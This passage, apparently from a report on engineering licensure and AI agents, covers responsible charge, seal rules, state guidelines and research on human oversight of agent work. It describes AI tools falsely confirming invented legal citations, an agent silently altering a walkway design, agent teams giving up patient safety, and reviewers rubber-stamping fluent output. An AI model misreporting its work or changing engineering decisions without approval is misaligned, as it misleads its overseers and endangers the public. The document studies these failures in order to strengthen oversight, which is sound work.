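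The board relied on two of its older cases. In Case 90-6, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting, provided they had directed and controlled the work. In Case 98-3, an engineer had bought a CD-ROM marketed as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, and then offered design services without experience in that field. The board called this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A was competent, so the fault was insufficient checking.

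### How far an agent resembles an intern

The board compared using AI responsibly to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, question and understand the result, and accept it only once it meets professional standards. Engineer A skipped these steps for the plans.

Comparing agents to interns gives engineers a procedure they already know, and it means they can't excuse a mistake by blaming the software. But interns make supervision easier in ways that agents may not. An intern who spends two weeks on a set of plans will probably ask a dozen questions that show the engineer what the intern has understood. An agent may finish the same plans in an hour without asking anything. An intern's poor work is often easy to recognize, but an agent can draw a neat, complete-looking sheet that lacks a safety feature. A supervisor also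 learns what an intern does well, while an agent's abilities can change with the next model.

An engineer who supervises an agent therefore has to plan occasions for questions. For the groundwater plans, Engineer A could have asked for a list of the applicable safety regulations before drawing began. The missing features might then have been obvious while they were still easy to add.

### What responsible charge rules out

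NSPE's *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023) explains that a PE who seals a document is stating that they had responsible charge of the work and that the work is competent and meets professional standards. A seal is therefore improper if the engineer had no part in preparing the plans, even if the plans are perfect.

The guide quotes the model law of NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, which defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". NSPE's own position requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, doesn't count. State definitions vary, and a state board's rules take precedence over NSPE's.

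Under NSPE's definition, reviewing finished documents is not enough for sealed work, however careful the review. An engineer who gives an agent a one-line request in the evening and spends the whole next day checking the drawings has still only reviewed documents after the agent prepared them.

Case 24-2 suggests that the board may apply the definition less strictly than this. Engineer A also reviewed the report after the AI had drafted it, yet the board found that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control. Engineer A had collected the information, refined the prompts and known the site for over a year, which may explain the difference, but the board emphasised the thorough review. A report is also easier to control after it is drafted than a set of plans, because a reader can check each statement against a source, whereas a safety feature missing from the plans leaves nothing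 on the sheet to check.

Engineers have an established procedure for taking responsibility for a design begun by someone else. NSPE's guide says that a PE who takes over from another must review all the calculations, assemble a complete file and be able to endorse the design and its components. This procedure assumes that the earlier engineer had responsible charge, which an agent can't have, but it still indicates how much work it would take to review an agent's finished design adequately. For many designs, such a review would save the engineer little time compared with supervising the agent from the start.

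Human-on-the-loop work is harder to classify. NSPE's definition allows "others" to make engineering decisions under the PE's supervision, but it doesn't specify whether "others" includes software. If it does, an engineer may let an agent make decisions while watching and correcting it, much as with an intern. If it doesn't, the engineer must make every engineering decision personally, and the agent may only carry them out. The board supports the first reading when it compares AI to an intern, and the second when it calls AI a tool.

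On either reading, the engineer doesn't have to approve commands that involve no engineering decision, such as converting a file or redrawing a sheet. Choosing how a walkway hangs from a roof is an engineering decision, and an engineer who could have intervened but was looking at something else has not supervised it.

### An engineer who approves the plan and checks the output

Suppose an agent designs a hanging walkway. The engineer approves a plan to apply the building code's loads, size the beams and rods, check them and draw the details, with one continuous rod at each hanger. The agent then finds that no supplier stocks a rod with such a long thread, so it draws two rods instead. It reruns the rod checks, which pass because the forces in the rods haven't changed. The next morning, the engineer receives a full set of drawings and a page of passing results.

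If the engineer reads only the results, the walkway will have the same fault as the one in Kansas City. An engineer who notices the second rod and calculates the connection will find the fault, but may still not have had responsible charge of that detail, because the agent made the decision and the engineer reviewed it afterwards.

If the approved plan had listed the engineer's decisions, such as the loads, the supports, the load path and the type of connection, and had required the agent to stop before changing any of them, the agent would have reported that the long rod was unavailable and proposed two rods. The engineer would have asked how the change affected the nut under the upper beam, then decided whether to allow it. Together with a check of the finished drawings, this arrangement probably satisfies NSPE's definition, because the engineer takes part from the first constraints to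 the last drawing and makes each engineering decision. The agent can carry out the hundreds of steps between those decisions.

The first GKN engineer's session came close to this approach, since the plan listed all four deviations in the load file before the agent processed the file. The session didn't involve a seal, but an engineer who needs one could work the same way. Because the agent may not recognise a change as an engineering decision, the engineer should also use conventional software to compare the final model with the approved one and list every added, removed or altered part.

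### NCEES and North Carolina

In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). A month later, NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI at its annual meeting. Delegates there represented 67 of its 69 member boards, according to NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025).

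The statement isn't law. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the full text to its licensees in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explains that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule. The statement calls for each state's board to develop specific guidelines or rules. North Carolina's guidelines have more force in that state because they explain how an existing rule against sealing work without responsible charge applies to AI.

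| | NCEES statement | North Carolina guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's involvement | Oversees and validates all critical processes | Reviews both work in progress and the final product, with authority to change or reject either |
| Input data | Documents the data sources | Uses only verified data and controls every change to them |
| Checking | Makes independent checks before using the results | Can reproduce the output without any AI program |
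| Competence | Does not use AI to practise outside it | Should already have it, through education and experience |
| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, calculations, processing methods, assessments of the AI tools and validation procedures |

The NCEES statement requires checks before implementation but doesn't mention work in progress, so a firm might argue that a thorough review at the end is enough. North Carolina requires supervision throughout the development of the work, so a final review alone wouldn't be enough there.

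North Carolina's rule on inputs also affects how a firm sets up an agent. An agent with web access may take a steel's strength from a supplier's page and use a number the engineer has not verified. To keep control of the inputs, the firm could restrict the agent to a folder of approved documents, or have it list every value it found elsewhere and wait for the engineer to confirm them.

### Reproducing a large computation without AI

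North Carolina's most demanding condition requires the engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". An engineer can do this for the office floor beam in a few minutes with a calculator. Whether an engineer can do it for a whole building depends on what counts as reproducing the output.

A structural model with 2,000 nodes has 12,000 unknowns, because each node can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. Nobody can solve that many equations by hand, so engineers already relied on conventional solvers before AI. But the guidelines exclude only AI programs. If the agent has saved the solver's input file, the engineer can rerun the solver and get the same forces within minutes.

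However, if the agent left out a floor load, the rerun will leave it out too. To reproduce the result independently, the engineer has to be able to build the input from the drawings and requirements. That might take three weeks for a large building, and few firms would pay for it on every project. The guidelines require the engineer to be capable of doing this, but not to do it each time. Read this way, the condition mainly requires that the engineer know how to do the analysis and have all the data needed for it.

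An agent might also compare 5,000 possible frames overnight and propose the lightest. The engineer could not repeat that search without similar computing power, but the public's safety doesn't depend on whether a lighter frame exists. The engineer should only need to reproduce the analysis of the frame the firm intends to build. They shouldn't have to arrive at the same frame either, since two competent engineers often choose different beams for the same floor.

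Some AI models predict stresses directly from a shape, without solving the equations. An engineer can't reproduce such a prediction by hand or trace how the model made it, but can run the same shape through a conventional solver and base the design on that result. If no conventional method can confirm the prediction, North Carolina's condition bars the engineer from relying on it, which is a sensible limit for work that needs a seal.

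Engineers could try to meet the condition by recalculating a sample. This is a good way to show that they are able to do the work, but a poor way to find isolated errors. If 4 of a building's 200 connections are wrong and the engineer recalculates 10 chosen at random, the chance of including at least one wrong connection is

1 − (190 × 189 × 188 × 187) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 19 percent

The engineer would do better to recalculate every connection whose failure could bring down a floor or a walkway. The hanger connection at the Hyatt Regency would have been a high priority.

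Engineers can therefore meet the condition for most large structural analyses if boards let them reproduce an analysis with conventional software and concentrate on the chosen design. North Carolina's guidelines don't explicitly settle either point. The NCEES wording, which calls for independent checks and verifiable results, is easier to apply to large computations but leaves more room for a superficial check.

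### Architects and the British professional bodies

In November 2024 NCARB, the council of US architects' licensing boards, took a position on AI, which Building Enclosure reproduces in *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024). NCARB holds that regulators should not restrict technology that helps architects protect the public, and that it has neither the mission nor the expertise to judge particular AI tools. It also holds that any rule on AI must keep the licensed architect in what US architects call "responsible control" and accountable for every document under the architect's seal.

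NCARB also planned to reassess whether the limits of responsible control suit AI tools. The term traditionally refers to the control and detailed knowledge that architects ordinarily exercise while documents are being prepared. As more architects delegate to agents, what they "ordinarily" do may change, and the standard could weaken without anyone rewriting it. The court in *Duncan* refused to let custom reduce an engineer's duty, which is a good reason for boards to set a minimum that doesn't depend on custom.

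Britain has no general equivalent of the US system of sealed plans, so it relies more on professional bodies to set expectations. CIBSE, the body for engineers who design heating, ventilation and other building services, formed an AI working group that includes engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from start-ups. The group's first objective was a position statement, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. CIBSE published the statement in November 2026, and it covers AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards in building engineering (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). The statement can guide CIBSE's members, but it doesn't determine who may design a building's ventilation.

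The surveyors' body RICS has gone further and issued a professional standard, which took effect on 9 March 2026. It is meant to keep members and regulated firms in control of their professional work (RICS, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, 2025). The standard applies to AI outputs that have a material impact on a service (RICS, *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*). Engineering boards could adopt a similar threshold, which would require a special record when an agent selects a pump but not when it corrects the spelling in a report.

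### Votes and disciplinary cases

A year after its 2025 statement, NCEES had not followed it with detailed rules. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the August 2026 annual meeting, and none names AI as its topic. One proposes defining a seal as a representation that the professional is in "responsible control" of the document, which is the architects' term. The motion would only instruct another committee to put the wording into the model law, and each state would then decide whether to adopt it. Using "responsible control" for the seal and "responsible charge" for the work could cause confusion unless the model law explains how the two relate.

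The same volume shows that fraud is a more immediate problem for boards. Contractors on freelance websites have used the names and seals of engineers who knew nothing about the work. The committee on law enforcement wants stronger security than a seal alone provides, but it recommended leaving the sealing rule unchanged until someone has worked out which measures to add.

In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a member of Arizona's licensing board, argues that investigators handling a complaint about AI should ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, rather than whether the engineer used AI. Cornett also recommends starting with administrative work, such as scheduling and summaries, before using AI for anything that needs a seal. That may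 be too cautious for a firm that can already test an agent on old load files. These are Cornett's personal opinions, not NCEES policy, but investigators can apply the test under existing rules.

No US board seems to have published a disciplinary decision about AI-generated plans yet, but cases without AI suggest how a board might rule. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer let someone else use his seal on land surveys he had no part in, and the board suspended licences over it. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, the other man had the seal embedded in his standard drawings and testified that "everyone does it". An engineer whose agent adds a digital seal to each finished sheet would be in a similar position. NSPE's guide recommends that the PE keep sole control of the electronic seal, so an agent should never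 have access to it.

A board can also discipline an engineer who did take part in the work but did it poorly. In Florida, an engineer sealed materially deficient fire alarm designs for a condominium. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order George Freijo, PE* imposed a $1,000 fine, costs of about $1,558 and further study, and restricted the engineer from fire alarm work. The charge was negligence, which doesn't depend on how the engineer produced the drawings, so in a similar case about Engineer A's plans, the board would not have to prove that AI drew them.

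### What to tell the client

The third ruling in Case 24-2 fits poorly with the NSPE board's own discussion. In the discussion, the board states that AI fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure, because engineers must give credit for engineering work. In the ruling, it treats AI like other design software, which engineers have no duty to mention. NCARB has also left open whether, when and how architects should declare their use of AI.

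In practice, confidentiality rules often require engineers to disclose their use of AI. NSPE's code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent. An engineer who wants to send site data to an outside AI service therefore has to ask the client first, which reveals the plan to use AI. The board describes uploading data to "open-source" AI software as practically the same as publishing them. That is true of some public services but not of open-source software in general, since a firm can run an open model on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. The risk to the client depends on where the data go and who can keep them.

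A client learns very little from a statement that the firm "uses AI". A more helpful notice for the groundwater plans would have stated that AI produced the first layout and Engineer A chose the safety features, and it would have listed the checks the plans had passed. Engineer A could not have written it honestly without first doing those checks. Disclosure does not shift any responsibility to the client, even if the client agrees to the use of AI.

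### Records that show who decided what

The records that NCEES and North Carolina list mainly cover data and methods. In a dispute about responsible charge, a board would also want to know who made each engineering decision, and when. The table shows what a firm should keep, using the hanging walkway as an example.

| Record | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Who designs each part, including the parts no tool covers | The engineer designs the hanger connections, and the agent sizes the beams |
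| Inputs | Each value, its source and the person who verified it | Crowd load from the building code, confirmed by the engineer |
| Instructions | The agent's task, its limits and the changes that need approval | "Stop before changing how any load reaches the roof" |
| Decisions | The options, the choice, the reason and the person who chose | One rod or two, with the engineer's calculation for the nut |
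| Files for a rerun | Scripts, solver input, and versions of the model and tools | The input file behind the final rod forces |
| Checks | The method, the result and what the check does not cover | Rods pass; connection not included |
| Changes after sealing | Each change and the approval of the engineer who sealed the plans | A fabricator's request for a different rod |
| Client's consent | Which data may go to which service, and what the client knows about the use of AI | Drawings may go to a named service, but not the hotel's security plan |

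The division of work would have been the most valuable of these in Kansas City, because it would have shown that nobody was assigned to design the connection. The record of later changes comes next. NSPE's guide tells engineers to make sure that design changes and on-site adjustments go back to the PE who sealed the plans, and to document the discussion. Because agents make revisions so easily, a set of plans may go through many more of them than before. The firm should lock the sealed version so that no agent or colleague can alter it unnoticed, and mark everything else as preliminary.

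An agent can keep most of these records automatically, and its log may be more complete than a busy engineer's notes. But the engineer should write the reasons for the main decisions. If the agent writes them, the record shows the agent's reasons, and a board can't tell whether the engineer considered the question at all. Time stamps can also count against the engineer. A log showing 300 approvals in four minutes, less than a second each, would be good evidence that nobody was supervising.

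## How well people check the work of AI agents

Licensing boards can hold an engineer responsible for sealed plans, but the engineer may still miss a fault. GKN's engineers reviewed the agent's load files and Seattle's staff reviewed every permit plan, but neither trial measured what share of errors the reviewers caught. Most of the evidence comes from other work, such as programming, tutoring and writing, and suggests that people often miss errors in AI output.

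### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and use agents weakens human oversight. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it may ask for permission so often that users stop looking at what they approve. Automation bias makes this worse, as does anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one saw before forming one's own. With long use, people also get less practice at the task, so they become less able to judge the agent's work.

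The claim about lost practice builds on research into older machines. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation," that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people who only monitor a process lose track of what it is doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite two studies of AI use. A 2025 observational study of endoscopists reported a risk of lost skill after they began using AI in colonoscopies, and another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

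These studies make the argument plausible for design offices but don't prove it. None of them followed engineers who supervised design agents. Engineers have more time to check a drawing than plant operators, who may have only seconds to react. The endoscopy study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the decline. The essay study looked at writing, which is different from checking.

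Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a fluent plan without reading it, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training on such approvals produces even more fluent plans. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before using them for training. A firm that judges its agents by how often engineers accept their work should check those acceptances in the same way.

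### Design teams before language models

Zhang, Raina and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Pennsylvania State universities tested AI help for designers before language-model agents existed. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), they gave teams a deep-learning assistant and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The AI improved the early results of weak teams but hurt strong teams both before and after the change.

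The teams in these tests designed a truss bridge, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, which attributes the strong teams' losses to mental overload and misplaced confidence. In related work on decision-making, people often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly, so they kept relying on its poor advice.

Other experiments had better results. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 people who designed drones with AI suggestions to 33 who worked alone, in two 20-minute sessions. The AI helped most with moderately complex goals and less with the hardest ones. Most participants were students with limited design experience. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better and adapted better to disruptions.

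Supervisors can also do harm by intervening. *Automating Engineering's Ideal Manager* (Brewer, 2021) describes an experiment in which either a person or an AI managed drone-design teams. The AI managers did at least as well as the human managers, who more often intervened in ways that hurt a team's performance.

The AI in these experiments did not carry out whole design tasks with engineering tools, and the researchers measured design quality rather than the share of errors people caught. The result for strong teams is still useful to a firm introducing agents, because a firm that looks only at average performance may miss losses among its best engineers when its weaker ones improve.

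### Wrong advice and plausible plans

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured how well people catch errors by giving them AI suggestions that the researchers knew were wrong. The participants were tutors and lay people recruited online, who had to make decisions about tutoring. When a wrong suggestion came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and lay people 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

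Expertise helped, but the experts got only about a third of these questions right. When the AI added written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, the experts' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Engineers may do better, because tutoring decisions leave more room for judgement than choosing a bolt size does. But a firm shouldn't assume that a senior engineer will notice a wrong answer that comes with a well-written explanation.

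*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used five writing tasks with AI-generated plans and drafts, and three of the tasks contained planted errors. Participants were generally better at accepting sound work than at rejecting faulty work. The study also compared prompts meant to make people think before accepting an answer. Only some differences between the prompts were statistically significant, so adding a question to the approval screen may achieve little.

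Plausible plans may also mislead people. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. People who took part in planning and execution could correct poor plans and fix errors, but taking part increased mental effort and sometimes made plans worse. It also did not teach them when to trust the result. The researchers think plausible plans may have led people to trust agents that were wrong. An engineer should therefore not treat having approved an agent's plan as evidence about the finished work.

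In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set an AI's error rate at 10, 30 or 50 percent on diagram tasks. People who saw more errors used the AI less. This reaction helps only with errors the engineer notices. If an agent misreads the units in one load file out of fifty and nobody notices, the engineer will think it read all fifty correctly and may check the next file less carefully.

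People who generally distrust AI output still need to check it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a survey in which 84 percent of developers used or planned to use AI tools, although more distrusted the output (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent).

### How experienced developers review agents' code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, most of whom used agents daily. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. They usually gave it small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers took four shortcuts when reviewing. The table gives an engineering equivalent of each.

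| Shortcut | Equivalent in a design office | Error that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of the work | The plan says "apply the supplier's loads" | Pounds entered as newtons |
| Treating passed tests as proof | The bracket passes its stress check | Vibration that nobody specified |
| Skimming the output | The engineer glances at the drawing | Bolt holes 0.9 mm out of place |
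| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | A mechanical engineer accepts a circuit | Two swapped pins |

The developers found it slow to read code they had not written. After an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

Some of the shortcuts were reasonable. Several developers checked prototypes less closely than code that other systems depended on, and one read and approved every line of that code. The interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which cites these interviews, so the two works are not fully independent.

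### Four missed faults or twelve

Suppose a firm has 400 drawings that contain 20 faults. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each drawing needs 40 hours. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults, four get through. If the reviewer has only three minutes per drawing and catches 40 percent, 12 get through.

An agent that doubles the number of drawings can cause this haste, because the reviewer then has to check 800 drawings in the same 40 hours. If the fault rate stays the same, those drawings contain 40 faults. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of them misses 24, six times as many as before.

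The next table returns to the original 400 drawings and assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Review | Hours | Average number of faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 40 | 4 |
| One hasty reviewer | 20 | 12 |
| Two hasty reviewers | 40 | 7.2 |
| Two careful reviewers | 80 | 0.8 |
| One careful reviewer, 80 random drawings | 8 | 16.8 |

On these figures, two hasty reviews take as long as one careful review and miss more faults. A second reviewer also helps less if both people overlook the same things. For example, if the four faults left after a careful review are all wrong material codes that only a metallurgist would recognise, another mechanical engineer may find none of them. The second reviewer should therefore have different expertise, or at least work without seeing the first reviewer's comments.

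Sampling misses most isolated faults, as the last row shows, but it works well for a mistake that an agent repeats. If the agent used the wrong tolerance on 100 of the 400 drawings, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty drawing about 95 percent of the time. The engineer could then search for the same mistake in the other drawings. A small sample is a sensible first step because it can show that a batch isn't ready for full review.

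Planted faults measure how well the review works. The firm adds known faults to copies of the drawings, keeps a list of them and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds the planted and real faults equally easily, then

real faults remaining ≈ real faults found × planted faults missed / planted faults found

A reviewer who finds 8 of 20 planted faults has caught 40 percent of them. If the same reviewer also finds 8 real faults, about 12 more probably remain. This estimate is rough, because finding 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. The firm should combine results from several batches and plant faults that resemble the agent's real mistakes, since obvious ones would make the reviewer's catch rate look higher than it is.

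### Agents that check other agents

Having another agent review the work costs less than having a person do it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs with one planted bug each. One set of programs contained textbook mistakes, and another contained bugs that broke rules of a particular field, such as tax or aircraft maintenance. In a test of four models from three families, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how hard the broken rule was to infer from the code. Each experiment used only five programs, so these rates are rough.

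The program with the maintenance bug called for maintenance only after an aircraft had reached its limits on both flying hours and cycles (flights), when reaching either one should have been enough. If the limits are 500 hours and 300 flights, an aircraft on 50-minute flights is due for maintenance after 300 flights, or 250 hours, but the program would wait until it had made 600 flights. The code looks reasonable, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. A firm should give the reviewing agent the relevant rules or turn them into conventional tests.

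Reading an AI's review can also change what people look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Engineers may do better to finish their own review before reading the agent's.

Dividing work among agents creates another problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients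 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both requirements, and the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will work by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

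Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task but explained the gap on the news task less clearly. In much the same way, the Hyatt Regency's engineers and steel fabricator had each left the other to make sure a connection was strong enough.

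Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did making every agent responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized to change any part of it. Averaged across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with ordinary teams.

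An Anthropic fellowship programme supported the study, which used only Anthropic's models. A design firm could still try the same arrangement, in which one agent tests the assembled design rather than its separate parts. That agent could share the other agents' misunderstandings, so an engineer would need to review its conclusions.

### A second AI and 46 false citations

A US patent case shows what can happen when the only checks on an AI's work come from AI. A California attorney uploaded documents about two patents to an AI tool and asked it for supporting quotations. At the attorney's request, the tool double-checked its work and confirmed that the quotations were verbatim. The attorney then had a second AI tool review the results. Only two of the 48 citations that reached the court were real, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. The attorney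 told the judge that the second tool missed the errors and "compounded the problem".

The US Patent and Trademark Office published an order reprimanding an attorney in August 2026, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026). *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) focuses on why a second AI did not protect the attorney.

One failure doesn't show how often a second AI tool misses errors. But conventional software could have searched the uploaded documents for each quotation and flagged the invented ones within seconds. Engineers can use the same kind of check, and they should not rely only on an agent to show that its sources are real. If an agent takes a steel's strength from page 12 of a datasheet, software can confirm that the number is on that page, and an engineer can confirm that it refers to the right steel.

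### Fewer approvals, with more time for each

Many people respond to these failures by asking for human approval of every step. Opponents argue that this makes people approve requests without thinking, and that asking for approval only at a few well-chosen steps is safer.

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps on a design and the engineer has an hour to review them. Approving every step leaves 12 seconds for each, while approving ten important decisions leaves six minutes. If a 12-second glance catches 20 percent of serious errors and a six-minute check catches 80 percent, the ten approvals are safer as long as

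0.8 × share of serious errors in the ten decisions > 0.2

or whenever the ten decisions contain more than a quarter of the serious errors. If they contain 70 percent, the engineer catches 56 percent of all serious errors instead of 20.

The catch rates are assumed, but the example shows that requiring fewer approvals is safer only if the firm knows where serious errors occur. It can learn this from past mistakes and, as software teams do, from the consequences of each decision. Conventional checks should cover as many of the other 290 steps as possible.

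An engineer who sees only ten decisions may also lose track of the design between them. When the agent asks whether it may move a support, the engineer may have forgotten which loads depend on it. Each request should therefore list what has changed since the last approval and what the decision affects. For sealed plans, the engineer must direct every engineering decision, even if there are more than ten.

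Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi largely agree that approvals should be selective. The table gives their main remedies, with examples for a design office.

| Problem | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer influences the reviewer | Record a judgement before seeing the answer | The engineer estimates the peak stress before opening the report |
| Too many requests | Set limits within which the agent may act alone, and group related actions | One review covers all changes to a joint |
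| Attention drops | Plant errors, and track review times and rejections | A missed planted fault leads to a break or retraining |
| Long supervision is tiring | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two engineers share an overnight solver campaign |
| Reviewers gain from approving | Separate the roles and drop volume targets | The project manager doesn't approve the drawings |
| Skills fade | Do some work without AI | Engineers regularly size a part by themselves |

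Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures. A reviewer who knows that the firm counts rejections can reject a few sound drawings. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. The three propose using several remedies together but did not test the combination, so a firm should try it on planted faults before relying on it.

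### Keeping the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute some people's expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that agents act instead of returning results for a person to judge, as search engines do, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. There is some evidence that users do adapt, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than newcomers did, though not necessarily at the right moments.

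Junior engineers may have more to lose, because they learn to check a design partly by doing the routine work that firms now give to agents. An engineer who has converted forty load tables knows roughly what force a 12-kilogram pump exerts in a shock and will doubt a figure of 133 newtons, while someone who has only approved the agent's tables might accept it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to the developer a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line but admitted to being no judge of the language.

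Supervising an agent can also teach people, as it did the second GKN engineer. A firm could have junior engineers prepare their first few load files by hand, compare them with the agent's and explain every difference. Later, they could review agent output in which the firm has planted faults. This would give them practice and show the firm when they are ready to review real designs alone.
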